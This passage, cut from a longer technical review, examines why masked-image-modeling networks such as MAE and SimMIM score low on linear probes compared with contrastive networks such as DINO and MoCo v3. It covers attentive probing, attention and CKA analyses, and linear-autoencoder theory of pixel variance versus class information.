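Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 0.01. The small coordinate needs a weight 100 times as large to have the same effect on the class scores. The gradient for that weight is proportional to the coordinate's value, so it is about 100 times smaller, and at the same learning rate the weight needs roughly 10,000 times as many steps. A higher learning rate helps only until the large coordinate makes training unstable. After a normal training run, the small coordinate still has little effect on the probe's predictions, however informative it is.

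DINO's features already seem to be well scaled, so normalisation has little to correct. Marks and colleagues used one standard set of training settings for all their models, which probably made the effect of normalisation larger, because a learning rate chosen for each model could have compensated for features that are small overall. In finetuning, normalisation also helped MaskFeat a lot on small datasets, where training took few steps, but only a little on large ones, as one would expect if poorly scaled features slow training.

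The scale of the features doesn't explain MAE's low probe score, though, since He and colleagues already normalised them before their probe. Removing irrelevant information from the features doesn't seem to help either. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) removes a component of masked models' patch features that reflects a patch's position rather than its content. Linear probing scores on ImageNet barely changed, because a trained classifier can learn to ignore such a component.

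### Whether the probe learns the task itself

An attentive probe receives far more input than a linear one. The 196 patch tokens of a ViT-B hold 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, as many as the colour values in a 224 × 224 × 3 input image, so in principle the tokens could be a scrambled copy of the image. The doubt about MAE's retrained block therefore applies here too, and a high score is evidence about the frozen features only if the probe is too weak to learn the task on its own.

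On MAE's ViT-B, the probe from Psomas and colleagues outscores the linear probe even with fewer trainable weights. They can shrink their probe by using $V$ to compress the tokens before the classifier. A version with 750,000 weights, slightly fewer than the linear probe has, scored 74.9%, 7.2 points above the linear probe. A version with just over 200,000 weights scored 70.3%, still 2.6 points above.

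Adding weights without attention helps much less. Inserting the matrix $V$, which has 590,000 weights, between the plain average of the patches and the classifier raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%. Two linear steps in a row are still linear, so this gain must come from easier optimisation. The single query, with 769 weights, reached 71.7%. A complete Transformer block on top of the frozen tokens scored lower than the paper's attentive probe, though it needs more than ten times as much computation. If probes succeeded by learning the task from scratch, the largest ones should have scored clearly higher.

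Another check is to run the same probe on networks whose class token should already be a good summary. DINO and MoCo v3 are two such networks, and their gains on ImageNet were near zero. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues also finetuned an MAE ViT-B on ImageNet labels through its class token, froze it, and probed it again. The class token scored 80.0% and selective pooling of the patches scored 79.1%. So the 769 extra weights help when the class token is a poor summary, but they don't raise the score of every network.

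The patch weights can even be chosen without training on labels. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues weighted MAE's patch tokens by the attention of DINO's class token and trained only the linear classifier. This scored 70.9%, compared with 65.8% for the plain average and 71.6% for the trained query, so MAE's tokens must hold the extra class information. But this pooling relies on DINO to locate the object, and MAE's own attention worked less well. Weights averaged over the attention heads of MAE's last block gave 67.8%, the same as the class token, and weights from its most selective head gave 66.3%.

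The trained query is partial evidence that MAE itself encodes which patches matter. The query is the same vector for every image, so it can pick out the relevant patches only if their tokens share something across a thousand classes. MAE's patch tokens seem to mark likely objects in a way that a linear function can detect, even though its class token does not use this information.

Psomas and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one task improves the features for another. They trained a probe on Food-101, a dataset of food photographs, and then used its pooled features to classify ImageNet images by nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 46.1% for the original MAE features. A probe trained only on car models reached 51.7%. These probes had learned nothing about most ImageNet classes, so they must have learned a generally better way of pooling MAE's tokens.

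A model can learn less of a task from scratch when it has fewer labels. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues found that their pooling raised the accuracy of MAE's ViT-B from 39.1% to 48.3% with 1% of the ImageNet labels, a larger gain than with all of them. On bird species, with only a few thousand training images, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.9%. Psomas and colleagues report that their probe closes 75% of the gap to finetuning with 5% of the labels, 72% with 10% and 50% with all of them. Those percentages make the probe look somewhat better than it is, because finetuning also gets worse when labels are scarce.

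One result fits the objection better. On MAE, the attentive probe had reached only 79% of its final accuracy after 10 of its 90 training epochs, and its accuracy of 60.0% was still well below that of the fully trained linear probe. On each of the 11 other models for which Psomas and colleagues report this, it had reached at least 97.9% of its final accuracy by then. The probe evidently has more to learn when it reads MAE's tokens. The most direct control would be to train an attentive probe on a network with random weights, which would show how much the probe can achieve by itself. Neither group included such a network in its comparison. The results for small probes make it unlikely that accuracy on a random network would be anywhere near 75%, but a measurement would be stronger evidence.

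### What remains of the gap

With the attentive probe, frozen MAE still scores 8.0 points below finetuned MAE on ViT-B and 6.6 points below on ViT-L. Not all of this gap should be attributed to good features that the probe missed. DINO also has a remaining gap of 5.0 points on ViT-B, and few people would say that its features are hidden. Training from scratch reaches 82.3%, which is 6.7 points above frozen MAE with the attentive probe. A network can therefore learn things from the labels that it did not learn from MAE pretraining, and finetuning lets it do so.

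The training recipe may also explain part of the remaining gap. The probes were trained on images with only random crops and flips, while the finetuned scores come from papers that used stronger augmentation.

Psomas and colleagues also tried changing the network slightly with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing layers. The best of more than 40 configurations scored 76.7%, only 1.1 points above the attentive probe on the frozen network. Combining LoRA with their probe gave 77.0%. Small adjustments like these are not enough to reach 83.6%. Either the network needs larger changes or much of the difference comes from the finetuning recipe, but this experiment doesn't show which.

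Better pooling also doesn't make up for MAE's weakness when labels are scarce. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, MAE reaches 48.3% accuracy with selective pooling, while Assran and colleagues got 67.0% from a plain linear classifier on DINO's features.

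## What masked and contrastive networks compute in their layers

Better pooling of the frozen patch tokens closes about half of MAE's probe gap on ViT-B but barely helps DINO, so the layers of the two kinds of network must arrange information differently. Three studies measured how. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared MoCo v3 with SimMIM, mostly on ViT-B. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng and colleagues, 2023) added DeiT, the ViT trained on labels, to the comparison and finetuned masked and supervised models on a wide range of tasks. *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compared MAE with MoCo v3 and DINO.

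### Attention maps and patch tokens

In each attention head, every patch spreads a total weight of 1 over all the patches. Attention distance is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by these attention weights. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a head that attended equally to all patches would have an attention distance of a little under 120 pixels.

Park and colleagues found much longer attention distances in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM, especially in the later layers. Xie and colleagues plotted each attention head separately and found that DeiT's attention is local in the early layers and global in the late ones, and that MoCo v3 closely resembles DeiT. In SimMIM, every layer mixes local and global heads, and the average distance shrinks slightly with depth.

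Distance doesn't reveal whether different patches attend to different things. For this, Park and colleagues used normalised mutual information. Pick a patch $q$ at random, then pick a patch $k$ according to $q$'s attention weights, and compute

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}},$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. If all patches have the same attention map, knowing $q$ says nothing about $k$, and the value is 0. If every patch attends only to itself, the value is 1.

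The NMI is far lower in MoCo v3's later layers than in SimMIM's. Nearly every patch in those MoCo v3 layers has the same attention map, usually the outline of the main object. Some earlier heads are exceptions, such as a few in the third layer with an NMI close to 1. The heads in MoCo v3's later layers also duplicate one another. Xie and colleagues measured how much the attention maps of different heads in a layer diverge, and found that the divergence almost disappears in the last three layers of MoCo v3 and DeiT but stays large in every layer of SimMIM.

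If all patches have the same attention map, the attention step adds nearly the same vector to every token. Park and colleagues observed this in MoCo v3. The tokens of one image move together and grow more alike, while the average tokens of different images move apart. In SimMIM, the tokens of one image spread out, but the averages of different images hardly separate.

They also saw little benefit from making MoCo v3 larger. ViT-B has more heads than ViT-S, which made SimMIM's heads more varied but hardly changed MoCo v3's, and the extra layers of ViT-L were mostly redundant. This could explain why masked models gain more from size. But they pretrained these ViT-S and ViT-L models for only 100 epochs, and used a quarter of the usual batch size for ViT-L, which may have especially hurt a contrastive method.

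### Shape, texture and depth

Park and colleagues also split the grid of tokens into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the image, such as the overall shape of an object, and high frequencies describe changes from one patch to the next. MoCo v3's features have much less high-frequency content than SimMIM's.

Linear probes' predictions fit this. On Stylized ImageNet, a dataset that alters the textures of images, the probe on MoCo v3 relied more on shape than even a supervised model did, and the probe on SimMIM relied more on texture. High-frequency noise also reduced SimMIM's accuracy more than MoCo v3's. Both differences persisted after finetuning but became much smaller.

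Park and colleagues probed every layer and found that SimMIM scored higher than MoCo v3 in the early layers and lower in the late ones. SimMIM's score fell near the end, where its last four layers also reduce high frequencies. Park and colleagues take this reduction as a sign that these layers act as a built-in decoder. The later layers of MAE's encoder don't reduce high frequencies, except for the last one. SimMIM's best layer still scored below MoCo v3's best, so the built-in decoder explains only part of the difference between the two models' scores.

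### Comparing the features of two networks

Shekhar and colleagues compared networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Run the same images through two networks and subtract each feature's mean. Let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of the features of images $i$ and $j$ in the first network, and $L_{ij}$ the same in the second. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

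The value is near 1 if the same pairs of images are similar in both networks, and near 0 if the two sets of similarities are unrelated. The formula uses only similarities between images, so the networks may have different numbers of features. Shekhar and colleagues used 1,024 images in batches of 32 and corrected for batch size.

CKA can be low even when two networks support equally good linear classifiers, because the features with the largest spread dominate it. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and one network outputs $(10a, b)$ while the other outputs $(a, 10b)$. Rescaling the weights turns any linear classifier for the first network into an equally good one for the second, but the networks' CKA is $200/10{,}001$, or about 0.02. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) also cautions that layers with low CKA can support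 related features and layers with high CKA can encode different ones. It adds that high values between a ViT's layers may partly come from the residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward.

By this measure, MoCo v3 and DINO are very similar until their last three blocks. MAE differs from both early on. The first quarter of its layers resembles the first half of theirs, and its remaining layers resemble their second half. The attention and normalisation layers differ most. In a nearest-neighbour test after each of the 12 blocks, MAE begins to fall behind MoCo v3 after the third.

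The loss seems to affect a network's features more than the masking does. Masked Siamese Networks (Assran et al.) hides patches, as MAE does, but trains the network to match views. Its features resemble those of MoCo v3 and DINO much more than MAE's.

Shekhar and colleagues conclude that the objective also affects feature similarity more than the architecture does. A ViT and a ResNet-50 both trained by joint embedding had more similar features than two ViTs trained with different objectives. The evidence is weaker for reconstruction, because an MAE ViT and a convolutional network trained the same way were only about as similar, at matching depths, as two ViTs with different objectives. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) studies 64 vision models and finds that the objective is important in determining whether similarities between models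 hold from one dataset to another. It notes that objective, architecture, size and training data are often correlated across models.

CKA also groups the networks differently from the attention maps. Xie and colleagues compared the layers within each network and got CKA values of 0.9 to 1.0 for SimMIM and about 0.5 to 1.0 for DeiT. MoCo v3's values were similar to SimMIM's, although its attention maps look like DeiT's.

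### What MAE's class token lacks

Shekhar and colleagues trained linear probes on the class tokens of several layers at once.

| Frozen ViT-B | Last layer (%) | Last and best earlier layer (%) | All layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 67.7 | 69.5 | 70.1 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| DINO | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.2 |

Adding features from earlier layers to the probe's input raised MAE's score by 2.4 points but barely raised the scores of the other two models. Giving the probe a second copy of the last layer's features didn't help, so a larger input alone doesn't explain MAE's gain.

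A three-layer nonlinear probe on the last class token alone raised MAE's score by only 1.3 points. Attentive pooling of the patch tokens had raised it by 7.9 points on the same kind of network, so most of the class information that the linear probe misses seems to be in the patch tokens. He and colleagues also gained more, 5.6 points, by retraining half of the last block, but they used a larger network, pretrained weights and a finetuning recipe.

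Shekhar and colleagues tested what the class token contains by training an image generator that receives only this vector. Whatever stays the same across its samples must come from the vector. The generated animals faced either way with MoCo v3 or DINO features, but always faced the same way as in the original image with MAE features. This is expected for MoCo v3 and DINO, which learn to give matching outputs for mirrored views. MAE needs the direction to reconstruct the right pixels, though the direction rarely matters for naming the object.

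Spatial detail is more useful for detection. Shekhar and colleagues trained detectors on COCO with the ViT frozen and, separately, with all weights trainable.

| Pretraining of the ViT-B | Frozen | Frozen, small objects | Frozen, large objects | Finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 30.3 | 18.7 | 39.9 | 51.6 |
| MoCo v3 | 28.8 | 15.5 | 40.2 | 48.8 |
| DINO | 32.6 | 19.9 | 44.1 | 47.7 |
| DINO without multi-crop | 30.0 | 17.6 | 40.8 | – |

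MAE beat MoCo v3 even with frozen features, and its whole advantage came from smaller objects. Shekhar and colleagues write that MAE outperforms joint-embedding models on this test, but it outperforms DINO only when DINO is trained without multi-crop. The standard DINO model scored highest with frozen features and lowest after finetuning, so a model's frozen score does not always predict how well it will do after finetuning, even on the same task.

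### How finetuning reorganises MAE

After finetuning on ImageNet labels, MAE's features closely resemble those of a MoCo v3 or DINO network trained without labels. The attention and normalisation layers, which had differed most, become the most similar. The fully connected layers become more similar in the early and middle blocks but less similar in the late ones.

Finetuning MAE with labels also changes its class token. Adding earlier layers to the probe no longer helps, because the last class token already contains their useful information. Images generated from that token can face left or right. MAE therefore learns from labels some of the same invariances that joint-embedding methods learn from altered views.

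Shekhar and colleagues also measured how directly the weights moved. They compared the distance between the first and last weights with the length of the path between them, adding up the steps from epoch to epoch:

$$\frac{\lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \theta_t - \theta_{t-1} \rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means a straight path. MAE's attention layers took a straighter path than those of MoCo v3 and DINO, which has been suggested as the reason MAE can overtake them after little finetuning. But a network that has to move further may also move more steadily in one direction, so the straighter path isn't strong evidence that MAE's starting point is better.

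Park and colleagues found that after finetuning, SimMIM still used higher frequencies than MoCo v3, but the attention maps in its last layers varied much less from patch to patch than before. They also found that resetting early pretrained blocks before finetuning hurt SimMIM more than MoCo v3, while resetting late blocks generally hurt it less, though they ran this experiment only once. The benefit of SimMIM pretraining thus seems to come mostly from the early layers, and finetuning largely rewrites the late ones.

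Part of this pattern may not be specific to reconstruction. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) compares pretrained encoders, including MAE and JEPA (which predicts features), with their finetuned versions. After finetuning to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, CKA dropped sharply in the later layers.

### Tasks that need geometry or fine detail

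Xie and colleagues finetuned two versions of SwinV2-B, a Transformer that computes attention within local windows. They pretrained one with SimMIM and the other with labels, both on ImageNet-1K.

| Task | Labels | SimMIM |
|---|---|---|
| Seven general classification datasets, mean (%) | 89.7 | 86.1 |
| Food (%) | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| Bird species (%) | 81.8 | 83.7 |
| iNaturalist 2018 wildlife (%) | 77.7 | 79.6 |
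| Human pose, COCO (average precision) | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Human pose, crowded scenes (average precision) | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| Indoor depth, NYUv2 (error, lower is better) | 0.352 | 0.304 |
| Object tracking, LaSOT (success score) | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| Object detection, COCO (average precision) | 51.9 | 52.9 |

Supervised pretraining helped most on datasets such as CIFAR-10, whose classes ImageNet already covers. SimMIM, the masked model, did better on the other tasks. Its depth error was 14% lower, though its lead in tracking was small. Pretraining the supervised model on the larger ImageNet-22K raised its COCO pose score to 75.9, still below SimMIM's 77.6. In detection, SimMIM learned to locate objects faster than the supervised model but was slower to learn to classify them.

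The table doesn't include contrastive models, so these results provide little direct evidence about them. MoCo v3 might have weaknesses similar to DeiT's, but this is an inference from the resemblance between their attention.

Xie and colleagues tested whether the supervised model's uniform late layers do harm. They removed the last two to eight layers before finetuning, and the smaller supervised network did better than the full one on pose estimation and about as well on depth. The masked model did not benefit from the removal. The late supervised layers were evidently unhelpful for pose, but this could be because they had specialised in ImageNet classes rather than because their heads were alike.

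### Why uniform tokens suit a linear probe

The three studies support a common explanation, which a little algebra makes clearer. Write each patch token as $z_i = m + d_i$, where $m$ is the average over the image and the deviations $d_i$ add up to zero. A linear probe on the averaged tokens computes

$$W\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i = W m,$$

so the deviations cancel. If the tokens are nearly uniform, as in MoCo v3's late layers, the probe loses little. If they vary a lot, the probe misses whatever the variation encodes. An attentive probe with weights $a_i$ receives $m + \sum_i a_i d_i$ and recovers some of it, and finetuning can train later layers to use the rest.

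Invariance helps the probe in a second way. Suppose the averages $m$ for two equally common classes are normally distributed around $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The best linear classifier then has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the centres are 2 apart, accuracy is 84% for $\sigma = 1$ and 98% for $\sigma = 0.5$. The direction an animal faces, its colour and its position in the frame all add to $\sigma$. Matching altered views removes much of this variation during pretraining, whereas a pixel loss preserves what explains pixel variance, whether or not it identifies the class. Finetuning can learn from labels to ignore such variation, so it needs the invariance less.

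The measurements fit this account, but most of them are correlations across a handful of networks. MoCo v3 and SimMIM differ in their loss, augmentation and masking, and any of these could affect both the attention maps and the scores. Xie and colleagues varied SimMIM's masks and found that the settings with the best finetuned accuracy tended to have more local attention. This comparison keeps the method fixed, but changing the mask also changes what else the network learns. Park and colleagues came closer to a causal test by retraining MoCo v3 with local attention, which lowered its probe score and raised its finetuned score.

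The link between varied tokens and good finetuning is the weaker half of the explanation. SimMIM loses much of the variety in its late attention maps when it is finetuned, so variety there can't be essential to the finished classifier. Park and colleagues also argue that uniform tokens make contrastive models unsuitable for tasks such as segmentation, which need a separate prediction for each patch, but in their appendix MoCo v3 outscores SimMIM on ADE20K segmentation, 39.7 to 35.4. These models were apparently pretrained for only 100 epochs, which may have put SimMIM at a disadvantage.

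### Newer evidence

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024) proved that masked and contrastive losses lead to different attention maps in a simplified setting. Their artificial images are divided into areas, one much larger than the others, and all patches in an area share a feature whose strength varies from image to image. Filling in a hidden patch requires the strength of its area's feature, which only the visible patches in that area reveal, so where a patch attends comes to depend on its location. The network can satisfy the contrastive loss using the large area alone. Because training starts with equal attention to all patches, the large area also has the most influence on the first updates, and every patch ends up attending to it. The proof covers attention in a ViT with one layer and one head, not probing or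 finetuning scores.

In most measurements on full networks, MAE's tokens are varied. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues found that MAE's patch tokens attend more to themselves, and more selectively to other patches, than those of joint-embedding models. MAE's class token, by contrast, attends to patches almost evenly. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) reports that MAE learns to cluster patches with similar patterns, while MoCo and a supervised ViT don't.

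Findings conflict on how local MAE's attention is. Park and colleagues found shorter attention distances in MAE than in MoCo v3 and DINO. But in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (February 2026), Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri measured distances of about 80 to 120 pixels in all heads and layers of an MAE ViT-B, even without masking. That is close to the value for equal attention to every patch. They took their comparison plot for an ordinary ViT from Dosovitskiy and colleagues and measured no contrastive model, so a difference in how they computed distance could explain the conflict. Near-uniform attention in every head is also unlikely given the selective patch attention that Przewięźlikowski and colleagues found. Even if the long distances are right, attention could still vary, since different patches can attend to different distant places.

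Shrivastava and colleagues also studied how MAE separates classes before finetuning. For ten ImageNet classes with 50 images each, they computed the main directions in which each class's patch tokens vary at each layer. The smallest angle between the directions of two classes grew with depth, and visible clusters appeared around layers 9 and 10, even among individual patch tokens. This supports the view that MAE's patch tokens hold class information, though separating ten classes is much easier than separating a thousand.

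Their robustness tests used a finetuned MAE. On the ten classes, accuracy fell from 89.8% with the mildest blur to 80.8% with the strongest, and it was still 60.8% after they hid the 90% of patches that received the most attention. Blur removes high frequencies, so a model that depended entirely on fine texture should have done much worse. On a broader set of corruptions, noise hurt MAE more than most other corruptions did, as expected from Park and colleagues' results for SimMIM. But without a contrastive or from-scratch network in the same tests, we can't tell how much of this robustness comes from MAE pretraining and how much from finetuning on labels.

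## Why reconstructing pixels can leave class information hard to read

A pixel loss counts all pixel variance equally, whether it comes from the shape of a dog's ear or from a change in lighting. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that a network trained by reconstruction therefore learns the features useful for recognition last. In their view, this is why masked autoencoders need finetuning and long pretraining.

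### Classifying images from part of their variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in pixel space along which a set of images varies most, and ranks them by variance. In photographs, a few directions account for most of the variance, and they look like broad patches of light and dark.

Balestriero and LeCun removed some of these directions from every image before training a classifier. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, a small ResNet reached 45% test accuracy with only the top directions, which carry 90% of the variance, and 55% with only the bottom directions, which carry 20%. (The two sets overlap slightly.) The bottom directions also gave higher accuracy on the other datasets, except those whose images have no background.

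Fine detail therefore matters more for recognition than its share of the variance suggests. But the top directions are also informative, since 45% accuracy is 90 times chance. The bottom set probably contains many more of the 12,288 directions, so the result doesn't show that a single low-variance direction is more useful for recognition than a single high-variance one. Because the ResNet could learn nonlinear features from the filtered images, its accuracy reflects the class information in their pixels, which may be more than an autoencoder extracts.

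### Lighting and class in two numbers

Suppose an image consists of two independent numbers. The lighting $l$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 100. The class $c$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1. A linear autoencoder with a one-dimensional code projects $(l, c)$ onto a line and reconstructs both numbers from the position on that line. If the line makes an angle $\varphi$ with the lighting axis, the mean squared error is

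$$100\sin^2\varphi + \cos^2\varphi = 1 + 99\sin^2\varphi.$$

The reconstruction error is lowest at $\varphi = 0$, where the code contains only the lighting and no probe can beat chance. A code that kept the class instead would have an error of 100. Finetuning could still reach 100% accuracy, but only by using the labels to learn to output $c$.

With a two-dimensional code, the autoencoder can output $(l, c)$ and make no error. The classes are now linearly separable, but the class coordinate is ten times smaller than the lighting coordinate, and a probe can easily underuse it. With 100 labelled images, the average of $l \times c$ is typically about 1 in size by chance, and the average of $c \times c$ is exactly 1. One step of gradient descent from zero weights is proportional to these two averages, so it gives both coordinates weights of about the same size. Lighting then dominates the score,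 and accuracy on new images is only $\Phi(1/10)$, or 54%, with $\Phi$ as before.

A probe trained to convergence with a squared loss ends with weights $(0, 1)$ and scores 100%. Adding a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ on the weights lowers accuracy again, to about 86% for $\lambda = 10$ and 58% for $\lambda = 100$, because a small coordinate needs a large weight. Finetuning can avoid this problem by enlarging $c$ and shrinking $l$ inside the network, so that a small weight is enough.

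More labels also help. With 10,000 images, the accidental average shrinks to 0.1, and a single step gives 84%. This fits MAE's weakness when labels are scarce. It also suggests that small scale alone may not explain the gap that remains with 1.28 million labels, although a real network has many nuisance directions instead of one.

Normalising each coordinate before probing would solve the problem in this example, but only because the class has its own coordinate, which a pixel loss doesn't require. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) derives the best linear encoder for a reconstruction loss and finds that it can include any invertible matrix $T$, because the decoder can apply $T^{-1}$. The encoder could therefore mix lighting and class by outputting $(l + c,\ l - c)$. Both coordinates then have variance 101, so after normalisation the class still lies in a direction with a hundredth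 of the lighting's variance. He and colleagues normalised MAE's features coordinate by coordinate, so their low probe score could still be partly a problem of scale.

### Why useful features can arrive late

The same example shows that a network can learn to reconstruct well long before it learns the class. Suppose the autoencoder reconstructs each coordinate by multiplying it by a weight $w$ that starts at 0. For a coordinate with variance $v$, the loss is $v(1-w)^2$, and each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $1-w$ by $1 - 2\eta v$. With $\eta = 0.005$, the autoencoder reconstructs the lighting exactly after one step, and the total loss falls from 101 to about 1. The class weight takes 69 steps to reach 0.5. Larger steps don't solve this, as with a probe on badly scaled features, because the lighting weight diverges at learning rates above 0.01.

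Balestriero and LeCun saw this order in convolutional and fully connected autoencoders, which learned the top directions first and the bottom ones only after long training. MAE's probe score was still rising after 1600 epochs, and the small MAEs that *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* trained on CIFAR-10 kept improving in probe accuracy after 1500 epochs. Both results fit this pattern. But MAE uses the AdamW optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight and may reduce the difference in how quickly the model learns the top and bottom directions.

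### How much class signal the top directions hold

Balestriero and LeCun also measured how well the two goals agree on real datasets. Let $t_j$ list the positions of the training images along principal direction $j$, scaled to length 1. Let $Y$ be a matrix with one row per class and one column per image, with a 1 where the image belongs to the class and 0 elsewhere. A linear autoencoder with a code of size $k$ keeps directions 1 to $k$ out of $D$. When all classes have equally many images, the alignment measure is

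$$\text{alignment}(k) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert Y t_j \rVert^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D} \lVert Y t_j \rVert^2}.$$

Alignment is how much a linear classifier can fit from the code, as a share of what it could fit from all the pixels. For images without backgrounds, alignment was already high when the code was 20% of the input's size. It was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar images but fewer classes. On TinyImageNet, alignment rose in a nearly straight line as the code grew, so only a code as large as the image would reach full alignment.

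The straight line is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure uses the training labels. Random labels would also give a straight line, since each direction would fit them equally well by chance. Linear classifiers trained on the raw pixels of photographs generalize poorly to new images, so much of the TinyImageNet curve could be overfitting.

Ghandikota's Brown University thesis, *The ’Ill-Posed’ Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, puts the class signal of direction $j$ on TinyImageNet at roughly $(j/D)^{0.2}$. The half of the directions with the most pixel variance would then hold about 44% of the signal. The thesis calls pixel variance and class signal anti-aligned, but by this estimate they are closer to unrelated.

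### Masking compared with Gaussian noise

A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted image and reconstructs the clean one. Balestriero and LeCun prove that Gaussian pixel noise does not change the class information that a linear autoencoder keeps. With noise of variance $s$, the autoencoder keeps the directions with the largest values of $v^2/(v+s)$, where $v$ is a direction's variance. This quantity grows with $v$, so the autoencoder keeps the same directions as it would without noise. In the lighting example with $s = 50$, the quantity is 66.7 for lighting and 0.02 for the class.

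Masking can change the ranking. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* works out the loss of a linear MAE with encoder $A$ and decoder $B$ that hides each patch with probability $m$ and reconstructs the whole image:

$$\lVert X - (1-m)XAB \rVert^2 + m(1-m)\lVert GAB \rVert^2.$$

Here $X$ holds the images, one per row, and $G^\top G$ is $X^\top X$ with correlations between different patches set to zero. The first term is an ordinary reconstruction loss. The second penalises reliance on information inside a single patch, since that patch may be hidden. With $S = X^\top X$ and $V = (1-m)S + m\,G^\top G$, the best code keeps the top eigenvectors of $S V^{-1} S$.

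To see what this favours, take a feature with variance $v$ that appears identically in $d$ patches. Its eigenvalue is proportional to

$$\frac{v d^2}{(1-m)d + m}.$$

Suppose a linear autoencoder must reconstruct every patch of an image but can keep only one of two features. The class feature has variance 1 and appears in two patches, while a nuisance feature has variance 3 and appears in only one. Without masking, keeping the nuisance feature reduces the squared reconstruction error by 3, and keeping the class feature reduces it by 2, so the model keeps the nuisance feature. With 75% of patches masked at random, keeping the class feature reduces the error slightly more, by a ratio of 3.2 to 3, because the model can still infer it when only one of its two patches is visible.

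However, the formula favours anything that repeats across patches, whether or not it identifies the class. Masking 75% of the patches boosts lighting that affects all 196 patches by a factor of 3.9, but boosts a class feature in two patches by only 1.6. If different patches are uncorrelated, masking makes no difference. Masking should therefore help recognition only when class features spread across more patches than competing features that don't identify the class.

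The results on real images are similarly mixed. In Balestriero and LeCun's linear analysis, masking improved alignment on CIFAR-100, mostly for small codes, but reduced it on handwritten Arabic digits unless the patches were single pixels. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* also reports that MAEs with small codes beat an ordinary autoencoder at estimating depth in street scenes.

For deep networks, the benefit of masking is much clearer. *How Mask Matters* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2022) reports that MAE's probe accuracy on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, fell from 61.2% to 17.4% without masking. But masking may not be the only form of corruption that works. *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) describes a deep denoising autoencoder that applies PCA to each patch and adds heavy noise to the result. This model largely closed the gap to MAE's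 probe scores of 68.0% and 75.8%. The theorem covers linear networks and noise added to pixels, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it does show that the theorem is a poor guide to how noise can affect deep networks.

### Equal reconstruction error, unequal accuracy

If class information takes up little of the pixel variance, two networks could reconstruct equally well yet differ greatly in how much of that information a probe can use. Balestriero and LeCun tested this with ResNet-34 autoencoders on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They trained some only to reconstruct and others with an added classification loss. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. A nonlinear probe also did much better on the networks trained with labels, so the limits of a linear probe don't fully explain the gap.

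This shows that a network can reconstruct images well and also have good features. But the networks with better features had been trained with labels, so the result isn't evidence that networks trained only to reconstruct differ this much from one another.

Ghandikota ran a larger version with 586 MAEs, again on Imagenette. Each MAE minimised the reconstruction loss plus $\alpha$ times the loss of a linear classifier trained alongside the encoder, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. A negative $\alpha$ trains the encoder to increase the classifier's loss, which makes the labels harder to predict from the features. Among runs with nearly equal reconstruction error, accuracy varied by 56 to 65 points, depending on the encoder and decoder.

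We can learn almost nothing about ordinary MAEs from that spread. Runs with $\alpha = 1$ scored 73% to 75%, while runs with no label loss ($\alpha = 0$) scored 9% to 11%, about chance for ten classes. A probe on an untrained network can usually do better than that. The classifier probably learned only through the label loss and so never trained when $\alpha = 0$.

Ghandikota also reports that accuracy jumps as soon as $\alpha$ becomes slightly positive, and attributes this to a reordering of principal directions. A simpler explanation is that the Adam optimiser divides each step by the typical size of the gradient, so the classifier can learn about as fast with $\alpha = 0.0001$ as with $\alpha = 1$.

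*From Linearity to Non-Linearity* provides better evidence because its MAEs were pretrained without labels. On CIFAR-10, reconstruction error kept falling as the decoder got deeper, but probe accuracy was highest with two to four decoder layers. A model with a single decoder layer reached 95.26% after finetuning, within 0.3 points of the best. Reconstruction error therefore predicted both scores poorly, though the differences between models were far smaller than in the experiments that added labels.

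### Partial collapse of the features

A network can also lose useful variety by representing nearly all images along a few directions of its feature space, which is called dimensional collapse. Zhang, Wang and Wang trace this to a similarity between MAE and joint-embedding methods. Suppose the visible parts of two car photographs could both fit the same hidden wheel. MAE has to predict that wheel from both, so its loss pulls their outputs together, much as a joint-embedding loss pulls together two views of one image.

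They prove that, up to constants, the MAE loss is at least

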